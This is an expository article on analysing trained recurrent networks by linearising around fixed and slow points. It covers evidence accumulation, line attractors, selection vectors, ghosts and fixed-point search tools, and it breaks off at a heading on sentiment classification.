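# Linearised Analysis of Evidence Accumulation in Trained Recurrent Networks

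## What it means to accumulate evidence, and how a nonlinear network is linearised

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time, such as the words of a review or successive samples of a noisy signal, and carries a vector of numbers forward from each step to the next. If the network gives a single answer at the end, the vector must retain whatever the early elements contribute to that answer. Linearised analysis is a way to find out how. The analyst looks for states in which a trained network barely changes from one step to the next, approximates its nonlinear equations near those states with linear ones, and uses matrix algebra to work out which inputs the vector retains and for how long. The method grew out of dynamical systems theory and theoretical neuroscience, and researchers have since applied it to networks that classify text and to models of decision-making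 in the brain.

Such a method is needed because training specifies what a network should output but not how it should produce that output. In *Opening the Black Box* (2013), Sussillo and Barak gave this as the reason for treating a trained network as an unknown dynamical system and studying it with the tools that physicists and mathematicians already use on nonlinear equations.

### A running total, and how fast it leaks

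In symbols, a recurrent network is

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad y = w \cdot h_T + b.$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $h_t$ is the hidden state, the vector that the network carries from step to step, and $F$ is the update rule. After the last step $T$, a linear readout with weights $w$ and offset $b$ turns the hidden state into the output $y$. For a yes-or-no question, the sign of $y$ gives the answer. In the simplest design, $F$ multiplies the old state and the new input by fixed matrices, adds the results and passes each entry of the sum through a squashing function such as tanh. The same notation covers designs with a more complicated $F$.

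Accumulating evidence means keeping a running total of many small inputs, none of which is decisive alone. A network that stores a number only has to keep it unchanged, whereas an accumulator has to preserve its old total while letting each new input change it. *Mechanisms of neural integration* (Barreiro, 2009) describes this operation as integration in the calculus sense, and "integration" and "accumulation" are interchangeable in this literature. For a sequence of discrete steps, the integral is a sum.

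The smallest possible accumulator has a hidden state of one number:

$$h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + x_t.$$

Starting from $h_0 = 0$, we get $h_1 = x_1$, then $h_2 = \lambda x_1 + x_2$, then $h_3 = \lambda^2 x_1 + \lambda x_2 + x_3$. Each step multiplies the existing total by $\lambda$ before adding the new input, so an input from $k$ steps ago is weighted by $\lambda^k$. At $\lambda = 1$ nothing leaks, and every input counts equally regardless of order. Recent inputs count more when $\lambda$ is below 1, while older inputs count more when it is above 1, and the total then grows without limit.

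To turn $\lambda$ into a number of steps, write the same decay as an exponential. Setting $\lambda^k = e^{-k/\tau}$ and taking logarithms gives $\ln \lambda = -1/\tau$, so

$$\tau = \frac{1}{|\ln |\lambda||}.$$

This is the time constant, the number of steps in which the trace of an input shrinks by a factor of $e$, to about 37% of its original size. The bars around $\lambda$ allow for negative and complex values, which occur once the state has more than one dimension. The outer bars keep $\tau$ positive when $|\lambda|$ is above 1, where $\tau$ measures growth instead of decay.

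How long a time constant needs to be depends on the length of the sequence. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used a set of Yelp reviews that averaged about 175 words. The last column below therefore assumes that the accumulator receives 175 inputs of size 1 in a row, so the correct total is 175.

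| λ | Time constant (steps) | Share of an input left after 175 steps | Total after 175 inputs of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.5 | about 0 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 17% | 83 |
| 0.999 | 999.5 | 84% | 161 |
| 1 | infinite | 100% | 175 |

With $\lambda = 0.9$, the accumulator is useless for a review, because the first word's contribution shrinks by a factor of about a hundred million by the end. Even at 0.99 the contribution loses five sixths of its size, and at 1.01 it grows to 5.7 times its original size. For a sequence of this length, $\lambda$ must therefore lie in a narrow band around $+1$. A value of $-1$ also avoids decay, but it flips the sign of the total at every step, so two equal inputs in a row cancel.

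Neuroscientists ran into the same tuning problem earlier, when explaining how people can hold their eyes still in the dark for about 20 seconds although a single nerve cell's response to input fades in a small fraction of that time. Seung (1996) proposed in *How the brain keeps the eyes still* that a network in the brainstem and cerebellum stores eye position along an attracting line of fixed points, created by precisely tuned positive feedback. In the one-cell version that Kleinfeld (2022) works through in *Linear recurrent networks*, stretching a memory from 100 milliseconds to 10 seconds requires a feedback strength of 0.99, and a strength of 1.01 makes the circuit unstable.

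### Fixed points, slow points and lines of them

A trained network has hundreds of hidden numbers and a nonlinear update rule, so there is no single $\lambda$ to look up. The usual way in is to find states where the motion stops. A fixed point is a hidden state $h^*$ that the update rule leaves unchanged while the input stays at some constant value $x^*$:

$$h^* = F(h^*, x^*).$$

The fixed points depend on the constant input $x^*$. For an accumulator, the natural choice is often $x^* = 0$ (no evidence), because we want to know what the network does with its total while nothing new arrives.

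A fixed point is stable if the network moves towards it from any nearby state, and unstable if some small displacement from it grows. Many unstable fixed points are saddles, which attract the state along most directions and repel it along a few. A stable fixed point is the simplest attractor, which Khona and Fiete (2022), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, define as the minimal set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow.

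One stable fixed point can't hold a running total, because every nearby state ends up at that point and the total is lost. Several stable points can store one level each, but a graded total needs a continuum. A line attractor provides this continuum with a curve of fixed points in the space of hidden states, and surrounding states flow onto the curve. Position along the curve stores the total. Evidence moves the state one way or the other along it, and the state stays where it is between pieces of evidence.

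Exact lines of this kind are fragile. In a network of linear units, as Khona and Fiete point out, the feedback has to cancel the natural decay precisely, and a small error in the weights breaks up the line. Practical analyses therefore also include slow points, which are hidden states that move so little per step that they are nearly fixed for the length of the task. Whether a point counts as slow depends on the task, so a state that drifts noticeably over ten thousand steps may be nearly fixed over a 175-word review.

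### Replacing the update rule by two matrices

Close to a fixed or slow point, a first-order Taylor expansion replaces the nonlinear update rule by a linear one. Write the hidden state as the chosen point plus a displacement, $h_t = h^* + \Delta h_t$, and the input likewise as $x_t = x^* + \Delta x_t$. Then

$$h_t = F(h^* + \Delta h_{t-1},\; x^* + \Delta x_t) \approx F(h^*, x^*) + J^{\text{rec}} \Delta h_{t-1} + J^{\text{inp}} \Delta x_t.$$

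The two matrices hold the first derivatives of the update rule at the chosen point:

$$J^{\text{rec}}_{ij} = \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial h_j}, \qquad J^{\text{inp}}_{ij} = \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j}.$$

The recurrent Jacobian $J^{\text{rec}}$ describes how a small change in the previous hidden state alters the next one. It plays the part of $\lambda$ in the one-number accumulator. The input Jacobian $J^{\text{inp}}$ describes how a small change in the current input alters the next hidden state, and the product $J^{\text{inp}} \Delta x_t$ is the input's immediate effect. At a fixed point $F(h^*, x^*)$ equals $h^*$, so subtracting $h^*$ from both sides, and taking $x^* = 0$, leaves

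$$\Delta h_t = J^{\text{rec}} \Delta h_{t-1} + J^{\text{inp}} x_t.$$

Maheswaranathan and colleagues use exactly this pair of equations, and most of the work on text networks follows the same pattern.

The one-dimensional network $F(h, x) = \tanh(0.99h + x)$ has a fixed point at zero. The slope of tanh at zero is 1, so the two "matrices" are the numbers 0.99 and 1, and the linear version is the leaky accumulator described earlier. From $h = 0.1$ with an input of 0.05, the linear rule gives 0.149 and the true rule gives 0.148. From $h = 1$ with the same input, the linear rule gives 1.04 and the true rule gives 0.78. The approximation is accurate near the point of expansion but poor far from it. The usual remedy is to expand around many points and use the nearest one.

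Each of those points has its own pair of Jacobians. For a network of the form $F(h, x) = \tanh(Wh + Bx + b)$, where $W$ and $B$ are weight matrices and $b$ is here a vector of offsets, the chain rule gives $J^{\text{rec}} = DW$ and $J^{\text{inp}} = DB$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the slopes of tanh at that state. The weights are the same at every point, so the Jacobians differ only because the slopes do. A unit far into the flat part of its curve has a slope near zero, so at that state it barely responds to the input or to the other units.

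The expansion around a slow point has a constant term, $c = F(h^*, x^*) - h^*$, which is the small step the network takes from $h^*$ under the input $x^*$. Sussillo and Barak set out when this term can be ignored. The displacement from $h^*$ must be large enough for the linear term to outweigh $c$, but small enough for the linear term to outweigh the second-order term. At a true fixed point $c$ is zero, so the first condition always holds and the linear approximation is valid in some region around the point. Around a slow point the valid region is roughly a shell, and if the drift is too fast there may be no valid region. The drift also accumulates. In a direction where nothing decays, a drift of 0.0001 per step adds up to 0.0175 after 175 steps, which is negligible if a typical piece of evidence moves the state by 1 but larger than the effect of the evidence if it moves the state by 0.01.

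### What is left of an input k steps later

Suppose the network starts at the fixed point and apply the linear rule repeatedly. After one step the displacement is $J^{\text{inp}} x_1$. After two it is $J^{\text{rec}} J^{\text{inp}} x_1 + J^{\text{inp}} x_2$. Carrying on to the end of the sequence gives

$$\Delta h_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (J^{\text{rec}})^{T-t} J^{\text{inp}} x_t.$$

In this approximation, the effects of separate inputs add, so the analyst can follow each input separately. With $k = T - t$ steps remaining, the input $x_t$ contributes $(J^{\text{rec}})^k J^{\text{inp}} x_t$.

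High powers of a large matrix are hard to read directly, and eigenvectors make them easy. A right eigenvector $r$ of $J^{\text{rec}}$ is a direction that the matrix only stretches or shrinks: $J^{\text{rec}} r = \lambda r$. The number $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. Put all the right eigenvectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $R$ and the eigenvalues on the diagonal of a matrix $\Lambda$. Then $J^{\text{rec}} R = R \Lambda$, and multiplying by the inverse of $R$ gives $J^{\text{rec}} = R \Lambda L$ with $L = R^{-1}$. The rows of $L$ are the left eigenvectors $\ell$, which satisfy $\ell^\top J^{\text{rec}} = \lambda \ell^\top$. Since $LR$ is the identity matrix, the inner factors cancel in every power:

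$$(J^{\text{rec}})^2 = R \Lambda L R \Lambda L = R \Lambda^2 L, \qquad (J^{\text{rec}})^k = R \Lambda^k L.$$

Multiplying out, with one term for each of the $N$ eigenvalues, gives the formula on which the rest of the analysis depends:

$$(J^{\text{rec}})^k J^{\text{inp}} x_t = \sum_{a=1}^{N} \lambda_a^k \; r_a \, \left( \ell_a \cdot J^{\text{inp}} x_t \right).$$

Each term corresponds to a mode, a pattern of activity that evolves independently of the others and behaves like a one-number accumulator with its own $\lambda$. The dot product $\ell_a \cdot J^{\text{inp}} x_t$ is the amount of the input's effect that enters mode $a$. The factor $\lambda_a^k$ is the fraction of that amount left after $k$ steps, and $r_a$ is its direction in the hidden state. The readout gives that direction a weight of $w \cdot r_a$ in the answer. An input can permanently change the hidden state without affecting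 the answer if the lasting change is orthogonal to $w$.

(The formula needs a full set of eigenvectors. Repeated eigenvalues can spoil this, as Barreiro notes, and then call for a modified expression. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and make the state spiral; their magnitude still sets the rate of decay.)

The same formula determines stability. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) states the rule now in use, that a network contracts along an eigenvector when $|\lambda| < 1$, expands when $|\lambda| > 1$, and is marginally stable when $|\lambda| \approx 1$. If an eigenvalue is exactly 1, stability depends on the terms dropped from the Taylor expansion. Some papers describe their networks in continuous time, with equations for the rate of change $dh/dt$, which moves the stability boundary. An eigenvalue $\mu$ in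 continuous time corresponds to $e^{\mu}$ over one unit of time, so a mode that never decays has an eigenvalue of 0 in continuous time and 1 in discrete time.

A line attractor leaves a clear mark on these matrices. Let $h^*(s)$ trace out a smooth curve of fixed points as $s$ varies, with the input constant throughout, so that $F(h^*(s), x^*) = h^*(s)$ for every $s$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $s$ gives

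$$J^{\text{rec}} \, \frac{dh^*}{ds} = \frac{dh^*}{ds}.$$

At each point on a curve of fixed points, the curve's direction is a right eigenvector of the recurrent Jacobian with eigenvalue exactly 1. For a curve of slow points, this holds only approximately. An integration mode is one whose eigenvalue is close enough to 1 that the mode persists past the end of the sequence. If there is only one such mode, the sum over modes reduces to the single term $r_1 (\ell_1 \cdot J^{\text{inp}} x_t)$, which does not depend on $k$.

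### Where the memory lies and what gets into it

The surviving term contains two different vectors. The right eigenvector $r_1$ points along the line, the direction in which the network stores the total. The left eigenvector $\ell_1$ determines how much of each input gets into the total, so researchers call it the selection vector. Zhang, Feng and Min (2025) state in *Elucidating the Selection Mechanisms in Context-Dependent Computation through Low-Rank Neural Network Modeling* that the network integrates only the component of an input that lies along the selection vector, and the rest decays.

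It is tempting to assume that the two vectors point the same way, so that a push along the line stays and a push across it fades. In general they don't, and two hidden units are enough to see it. Let

$$J^{\text{rec}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first unit keeps all of its own value and adds half the value of the second. The second unit keeps half of its own value and receives nothing from the first. Because the matrix has a zero below the diagonal, its eigenvalues are the diagonal entries, 1 and 0.5.

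For the eigenvalue 1, the right eigenvector is $r_1 = (1, 0)$: the matrix sends $(1, 0)$ to itself. The line of fixed points is therefore the horizontal axis. For the eigenvalue 0.5, it is $r_2 = (1, -1)$, which the matrix sends to $(0.5, -0.5)$. Placing these as columns and inverting gives

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L = R^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

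($R$ happens to be its own inverse in this example.) The rows of $L$ are the left eigenvectors, so the selection vector is $\ell_1 = (1, 1)$. Multiplying the row $(1, 1)$ by $J^{\text{rec}}$ gives $(1, 0.5 + 0.5) = (1, 1)$, which confirms this. The selection vector makes a 45-degree angle with the line.

Suppose the network receives one brief input and then runs without further input. If the input's immediate effect is $(0, 1)$, at right angles to the line, its dot product with the selection vector is 1, so the formula predicts that the network ends up displaced by one unit along the line. An immediate effect of $(1, -1)$ has a dot product of 0 with the selection vector, so the formula predicts no lasting displacement.

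| Steps later | State after (0, 1) | State after (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | (1, −1) |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| 2 | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.25, −0.25) |
| 3 | (0.875, 0.125) | (0.125, −0.125) |
| many | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |

The first input ends up entirely in memory although it had no component along the line, and the second vanishes although it began with a component of 1 along the line. This happens because half of the second unit's value moves to the first unit at each step, and the first unit keeps everything it receives. For the first input, the transfers add up to $0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + \dots = 1$. For the input $(1, -1)$, the transfers have the same sizes but are negative, so they cancel the first unit's initial value of 1. In both columns, the sum of the two coordinates, which is the dot product with $(1, 1)$, stays constant from top to bottom.

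Measuring an input's importance by how far it moves the state along the line on arrival would get both cases backwards. The size of the input's effect doesn't determine its importance either: an effect of $(10, -10)$ produces no lasting movement along the line, while one of $(0.1, 0.1)$ produces a lasting movement of 0.2. *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* (Pagan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes three small systems that all receive the same input effect, $(1, 0.8)$. The line of fixed points is nearly parallel to that effect in the first system, about 45 degrees from it in the second, and nearly at right angles to it in the third. The state finally moves 0.2 along the line in all three, because their selection vectors differ in a way that keeps the dot product with the input effect the same.

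The only constraint relating the two vectors is that their dot product $\ell_1 \cdot r_1$ must equal 1, because $L$ is the inverse of $R$. If $r_1$ is scaled to length 1 and the angle between the vectors is $\theta$, the selection vector $\ell_1$ has length $1/\cos\theta$, as Pagan and colleagues derive. In the example, the angle is 45 degrees, so the length is $\sqrt{2}$. As the angle approaches 90 degrees, the selection vector gets longer, and a small input along it produces a large displacement on the line.

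The left and right eigenvectors of a real matrix $A$ coincide if $A$ is normal, meaning that $A A^\top = A^\top A$, because the eigenvectors of a normal matrix are at right angles to one another. Symmetric matrices are normal. Kleinfeld gives a two-cell example in which each cell excites itself and inhibits the other with equal strength. This circuit integrates the difference between its two inputs, while the part they have in common decays. The direction that decays is at right angles to the line. But Pagan and colleagues warn against building intuitions on such cases. A matrix with randomly drawn entries has zero probability of being exactly symmetric, and ordinary training does not push it towards symmetry.

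Non-normal matrices can also produce temporary growth in a system that eventually decays. Barreiro gives a two-variable example in continuous time with eigenvalues $-0.05$ and $-0.06$ and a one-way connection of strength 10 from the second variable to the first. When the system starts at $(1, 1)$, the first variable climbs to about 67 before it decays. Changing the second eigenvalue to $-1.05$ reduces the peak to about 9. The eigenvalues determine where such a system ends up, but a sequence can finish during the climb, and the readout then acts on a state that still contains the transient.

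## A network that averages its last two inputs: how slow points are found and used

Linearising a trained network requires a point to expand around, which first has to be found. In 2013, Sussillo and Barak proposed a way to search for such points, and many later analyses of trained networks use it or a similar method. They tried it on three networks, each trained on a deliberately simple task. The most useful of the three for understanding memory receives numbers at random times and has to output the average of the last two.

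### Searching for states where the motion stops

Their networks run in continuous time:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = F(x), \qquad F(x) = -x + W\tanh(x) + Bu + b.$$

Here $x$ is the hidden state, $u$ is the input, and $F$ gives the velocity of the state instead of the next state. Each unit leaks towards zero while the other units and the input push it up or down. To find states that barely move, Sussillo and Barak defined

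$$q(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|F(x)|^2,$$

which is half the squared speed, or the kinetic energy of an object of mass 1. It is never negative, and it equals zero only at a fixed point. For a network that runs in discrete steps, the same formula works with the change per step, $F(h, x) - h$, in place of the velocity.

It may seem simpler to run the network until it settles. That finds stable fixed points, and running the equations backwards finds points that repel in every direction, but neither finds saddles. Minimising $q$ finds all of them, because the optimiser moves downhill on $q$ and does not follow the path that the network itself would take. The procedure has four steps:

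1. Run the trained network on typical inputs and keep a random sample of the states it passes through. Starting from these keeps the search near states that the network uses.
2. Hold the input at a constant value, freeze the weights, and adjust $x$ from each starting state so as to reduce $q$.
3. Sort the results. If $q$ has fallen to the numerical tolerance of the optimiser, the point counts as a fixed point. If the optimiser gets stuck at a minimum where $q$ is larger, the point is a ghost. To collect slow points, stop each run as soon as $q$ drops below a chosen cutoff, whether or not a minimum is nearby.
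4. Compute the Jacobian at each point, with its eigenvalues and eigenvectors.

A 1,000-unit network that remembers three binary values shows why the saddles matter. From 600 starting states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of the three values, and most of the others were saddles with a single unstable direction. Sussillo and Barak varied the strength of an input pulse that flips one of the values. As the pulse grew stronger, the state passed closer to a saddle, until it switched to the other memory. Two other fixed points had four unstable directions each and no obvious use, so finding a point doesn't establish that the network relies on it.

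The slow points found depend on the constant input chosen in step 2. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, trained networks to work out position on a track from speed. The same network had a line attractor that preserved the position during unrewarded stops and a point attractor ahead of the current position during movement.

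Sussillo and Barak suggested extending the search to inputs that vary while the network runs. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) follows a moving fixed point in the Continuous Thought Machine, a network that performs a series of internal updates on an image. The fixed point shifts at every update, and the state lags one update behind it. The largest eigenvalue magnitude at these points has a median of 0.15, which corresponds to a time constant of about half a step. Such a recurrence loses its previous state almost at once, so finding fixed points does not by itself show that a network accumulates anything.

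### Where the linear version holds

Sussillo and Barak's two conditions for a valid linear description are that the linear term outweighs both the constant drift and the quadratic term. For a displacement $\delta x$ from a candidate point $x^*$, with $F'$ for the Jacobian of the velocity and $F''$ for its second derivatives, they read:

$$|F'(x^*)\,\delta x| > |F(x^*)|, \qquad |F'(x^*)\,\delta x| > \left|\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta x\, F''(x^*)\,\delta x\right|.$$

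The first inequality rules out displacements that are too small, and the second those that are too large. In one dimension, with drift $c$, slope $s$ and curvature $\kappa$ (all taken as positive sizes), the inequalities become $\delta x > c/s$ and $\delta x < 2s/\kappa$. Both can hold only if $c < 2s^2/\kappa$. How slow a point has to be therefore depends on the curvature there, which $q$ does not measure. Sussillo and Barak acknowledge that $q$ uses only part of the two conditions and that a more elaborate function might be more efficient.

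The linear version can stay accurate surprisingly far from the point of expansion. In their second example, a 200-unit network receives a constant input that selects one of 51 frequencies and outputs a sine wave at that frequency. For each input, the search found a fixed point in the middle of the loop that the state traces, far from the loop. The linearised equations at each of these points had one pair of unstable complex eigenvalues. The imaginary part of such an eigenvalue is the angular frequency at which the linear system rotates, and it closely matched the target frequency in all 51 cases. Sussillo and Barak checked the second inequality directly and found that the linear term was at least twice the size of the quadratic one on every trajectory. The linear equations don't determine the wave's amplitude, because an unstable mode grows in them without limit and only the nonlinear terms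 can stop that growth.

### A sheet of slow points

The averaging network has 100 units and two inputs. One input delivers one-second pulses with values between −1 and 1, separated by 5 to 30 seconds, and the other signals that a pulse is present. The network must store the last two pulse values, because the current average alone is not enough to compute the next one. After pulses of 0.4 and 0.8, the correct output is 0.6. If 0.2 arrives next, the correct output is 0.5, which the network can produce only if it still has the 0.8 stored. With each new pulse, the network must therefore discard the older value and keep the more recent one alongside the new one.

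A designer might solve this task with a plane attractor, a two-dimensional surface of stable fixed points on which position encodes the last two inputs. Training produced an approximate plane attractor, in which the points with $q$ up to $10^{-4}$ formed a two-dimensional sheet in the 100-dimensional space of hidden states. At every slow point, two eigenvalues of the Jacobian were close to 0, which in continuous time means that two modes hardly decayed. The other 98 modes decayed quickly.

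Only two points counted as fixed points. One attracted the state from both directions along the sheet, while the other attracted it along one direction and repelled it along the other. Even these may be ghosts, as Sussillo and Barak concede, since the optimiser stopped at values of $q$ around $10^{-21}$. Elsewhere on the sheet the state creeps. They made the creep visible by running the network for 1,000 seconds without input, whereas a normal trial lasted about 30 seconds. (For a network that makes decisions, *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) treats slow points as a curve attached to a stable fixed point instead of as an attractor in their own right.)

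Eigenvalues near 0 suggest how the memory works, but Sussillo and Barak also tested whether linear equations could replace the network. They collected 2,000 slow points and built a substitute from the linear equations at those points. At each time step, the substitute applied the equations of the slow point closest to the current state, including the small constant drift. The real network processed the one-second pulse because the input was strong. The real network and the substitute then each ran for 20 seconds from the state reached after the pulse, and a linear readout recovered the two stored numbers from both.

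The mean squared difference between the two was 0.0067 for the new pulse, now stored as the latest number, and 0.074 for the number that had moved into second place. The square roots give typical errors of about 0.08 and 0.27, for pulses that range from −1 to 1, so the substitute stores the new number well but shifts the old one only roughly. The trained network's own mean squared error on the task was around $10^{-7}$, so the linear pieces reproduce the mechanism far less precisely than the network carries it out. The test also covers only how the state settles after a pulse, because the substitute never had to process a pulse itself. The substitute always uses the nearest point by convention, and Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), who trained models to switch between linear pieces, list the choice of expansion point among the method's difficulties.

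Sussillo and Barak also checked whether their sheet depended on the fine tuning that an exact attractor needs. They added Gaussian noise to the recurrent weights, with standard deviations from $10^{-7}$ to 0.1, and tested 50 networks at each level. At a standard deviation of 0.006, the output drifted noticeably, but the average mean squared error stayed below 0.01. In one network with this much noise, the sheet was in about the same place, but every point on it had become faster and one fixed point now lay off the sheet.

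*Back to the Continuous Attractor* (2024) offers an explanation for this result. Noise in the weights upsets the balance that keeps individual points still, but the surface as a whole can survive if states everywhere approach it much faster than they move along it. In that case, a theorem guarantees that a small perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ shifts the surface by a distance of order $\varepsilon$. This condition applies to the entire surface, whereas $q$ measures slowness at one point at a time. A memory in such a network degrades by drifting faster, which may not matter in a 30-second trial.

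### Ghosts, and how long the state stays near one

A ghost is what remains after two fixed points have merged and disappeared. Sussillo and Barak illustrate it with two equations:

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = x_2 - \left(x_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{4} + a\right), \qquad \frac{dx_2}{dt} = x_1 - x_2.$$

Setting both velocities to zero gives $x_2 = x_1$ and $(x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2})^2 = -a$. For negative $a$ there are two solutions, a saddle and a stable point. They meet at $a = 0$, and for positive $a$ there is no fixed point. The function $q$ still has a local minimum at $(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{a}{2})$, where the velocity is $-\tfrac{a}{2}(1, 1)$ and $q = a^2/4$. Trajectories from a wide region converge and slow down as they pass this point.

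The Jacobian at the ghost is

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix sends $(1, 1)$ to $(0, 0)$ and $(1, -1)$ to $(-2, 2)$, so its eigenvalues are 0 and −2. Sussillo and Barak misprint the second as $-\sqrt{2}$. The state moves quickly onto the diagonal line through the ghost and then drifts along it.

The eigenvalue of 0 follows from minimising $q$. The gradient of $q$ is $F'(x)^\top F(x)$, which is zero at a minimum. If $F(x)$ itself is not zero there, the transposed Jacobian maps a nonzero vector to zero, so 0 is an eigenvalue. In discrete time, the same argument gives the recurrent Jacobian an eigenvalue of exactly 1. Every ghost therefore appears to have an integration mode, even in a network that does not integrate. The case for a plane attractor in the averaging network is stronger, because two near-zero eigenvalues occur at points across a whole sheet, while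 a minimum of $q$ guarantees only one.

Linearisation also gives the wrong answer for how long the state lingers. Write the displacement from the ghost as $u\,(1, 1) + v\,(1, -1)$. Substituting this into the two equations gives, without approximation,

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -\frac{a + (u+v)^2}{2}, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = -2v - \frac{(u+v)^2}{2}.$$

Because of the $-2v$ term, $v$ soon becomes small compared with $u$, which leaves

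$$\frac{du}{dt} \approx -\frac{a + u^2}{2}.$$

The time needed to pass the ghost, from far on one side to far on the other, is then

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \frac{2\,du}{a + u^2} = \frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{a}}.$$

The linear expansion drops $u^2$, which leaves a constant speed of $a/2$, so its travel times grow as $1/a$ instead of $1/\sqrt{a}$. The table compares the two travel times from $u = 0.5$ to $u = -0.5$.

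| $a$ | Linear expansion | With the quadratic term | Full passage, $2\pi/\sqrt{a}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 13 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 55 | 63 |
| 0.001 | 2,000 | 191 | 199 |
| 0.0001 | 20,000 | 620 | 628 |

For the smallest $a$ in the table, the linear estimate is more than 30 times too long. Both validity inequalities fail along the slow direction, where the linear term is zero and only the constant and quadratic terms remain. These are equal at $|u| = \sqrt{a}$, and the quadratic term is larger farther out. Linearisation is reliable for the fall onto the slow line, but analysing a slow drift along the line requires the quadratic term.

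Some networks depend on that lingering. *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (2025) describes a model in which a slow point stores the length of a delay before the network acts. In the two-equation example, a delay of length $T$ requires $a = 4\pi^2/T^2$, so for long delays $a$ must be tiny and set accurately. In the paper's one-dimensional model, which has to output 0 for a time $T$ and then 1, the effective learning rate scales as $T^{-4}$, so doubling the delay cuts it by a factor of 16. *A ghost mechanism* (2025) connects ghosts to abrupt learning, in which a network makes no progress for much of training and then suddenly improves. Ghosts appeared before the jump in networks with simple (low-rank) connectivity, and the paper extends the result to ordinary networks trained on working-memory tasks. The slow region in such a network measures elapsed time, but its eigenvalue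 alone would not distinguish it from a region that stores an amount of evidence.

### How slow is slow enough

No single value of $q$ separates slow points from fast ones. Sussillo and Barak plotted their sheet with a cutoff of $10^{-4}$ but used points just below $10^{-10}$ to build the linear substitute. They describe the second value as a compromise. A stricter cutoff improves the linear approximation at each point but leaves parts of the sheet uncovered, so the nearest point may be far away.

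These values of $q$ are easier to interpret as speeds, $\sqrt{2q}$. If one unit of time in the equations is one second, a state that kept its speed and direction for a 30-second trial would move 0.42 at $q = 10^{-4}$ and 0.0004 at $q = 10^{-10}$. By the same arithmetic, keeping the drift below $\delta$ over $T$ steps requires $q < \delta^2/(2T^2)$. For a review of 175 words and a permitted drift of 0.01, the cutoff is about $1.6 \times 10^{-9}$.

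Published cutoffs vary far more than the tasks seem to warrant, and several are not comparable. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) accepts a fixed point when $q$ is below $10^{-10}$ but defines $q$ without the factor of ½. Maheswaranathan and colleagues divide the squared speed by the number of units instead of by 2, so for a network of 100 units, their $10^{-10}$ equals $5 \times 10^{-9}$ on Sussillo and Barak's scale. *JEDI* (2026), which infers a network's dynamics from recorded activity, uses $10^{-15}$ for a network trained on a memory task and $10^{-9}$ for recordings from motor cortex.

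Relative cutoffs avoid part of this problem. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) runs each network for 32 times the length of the task and keeps states that move more slowly than a set fraction of the top speed, starting at one thousandth and relaxing from there. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* ranks about 1,000 candidates by $q$ and keeps the slowest 100. Ranking gives every network the same number of points, but the points are not equally slow. The resulting cutoff in $q$ was lower in networks with a wider spread along a connectivity gradient taken from brain scans, and the paper measures the effect of that same spread on stability. Part of the reported difference in eigenvalues could therefore reflect how close the points were to being fixed.

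*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) returns to the validity condition and looks for every slow point, local minimum or not, where the drift in one step is much smaller than the linear term. In discrete time, the linear term includes the state carried over from the previous step, so it does not vanish along an integration mode. This makes the condition easier to meet, but it limits only the drift in each step, not the total over a long sequence.

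Software now handles most of the search, and its default settings determine some of these choices. Golub and Sussillo published a toolbox in 2018, documented on ecosyste.ms' *FixedPointFinder* page. The user supplies starting states and a constant input, and the toolbox returns the points it finds and their Jacobians. It accepts any update rule that PyTorch or TensorFlow can differentiate. Two newer packages, rnntoolkit and canns, set the default tolerance for $q$ to $10^{-12}$.

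In rnntoolkit, this tolerance determines only when the optimiser stops. The optimiser updates all the starting states together until each one has met the tolerance or stopped improving, or until it has made 5,000 steps. It then returns points that never reached $10^{-12}$ along with those that did, so a user who wants a cutoff has to apply one afterwards. States that reach the tolerance early keep moving while the others catch up, and on an approximate line or sheet they may slide away from where they first became slow. Sussillo and Barak avoided this by stopping each run at its cutoff. The package renn returns points for each of several tolerances together with their squared speeds, which makes it easier to check whether a conclusion depends on the cutoff.

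A stricter tolerance cannot reveal a point that no starting state leads to. For networks built from piecewise-linear units with low-rank connectivity, *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) calculates all the fixed points exactly. In one network with 17 fixed points, an approximate search designed for piecewise-linear networks generally missed some when given the same amount of computation. Katz and Reggia (2016), in *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers*, trace curves through the space of hidden states instead of descending on $q$. No exact list of fixed points exists for the networks in most studies, and the usual safeguard is to start the search from many states, such as the 10,000 used in the 2020 sentiment study.

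## Sentiment classification: a running count of positive and negative words

Sentiment classification means deciding whether a review is favourable. It comes from practical language processing, and nobody specifies what the network should keep from each word, whereas a task such as averaging two pulses is designed so that researchers know in advance what the network has to store. Maheswaranathan and colleagues searched for slow points in networks trained to classify sentiment and concluded that the networks mostly keep a running count of positive and negative words. Positive words move the hidden state one way along a line, negative words move it the other way, and its position at the end of the review determines the classification.

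### Four kinds of network, three sets of reviews

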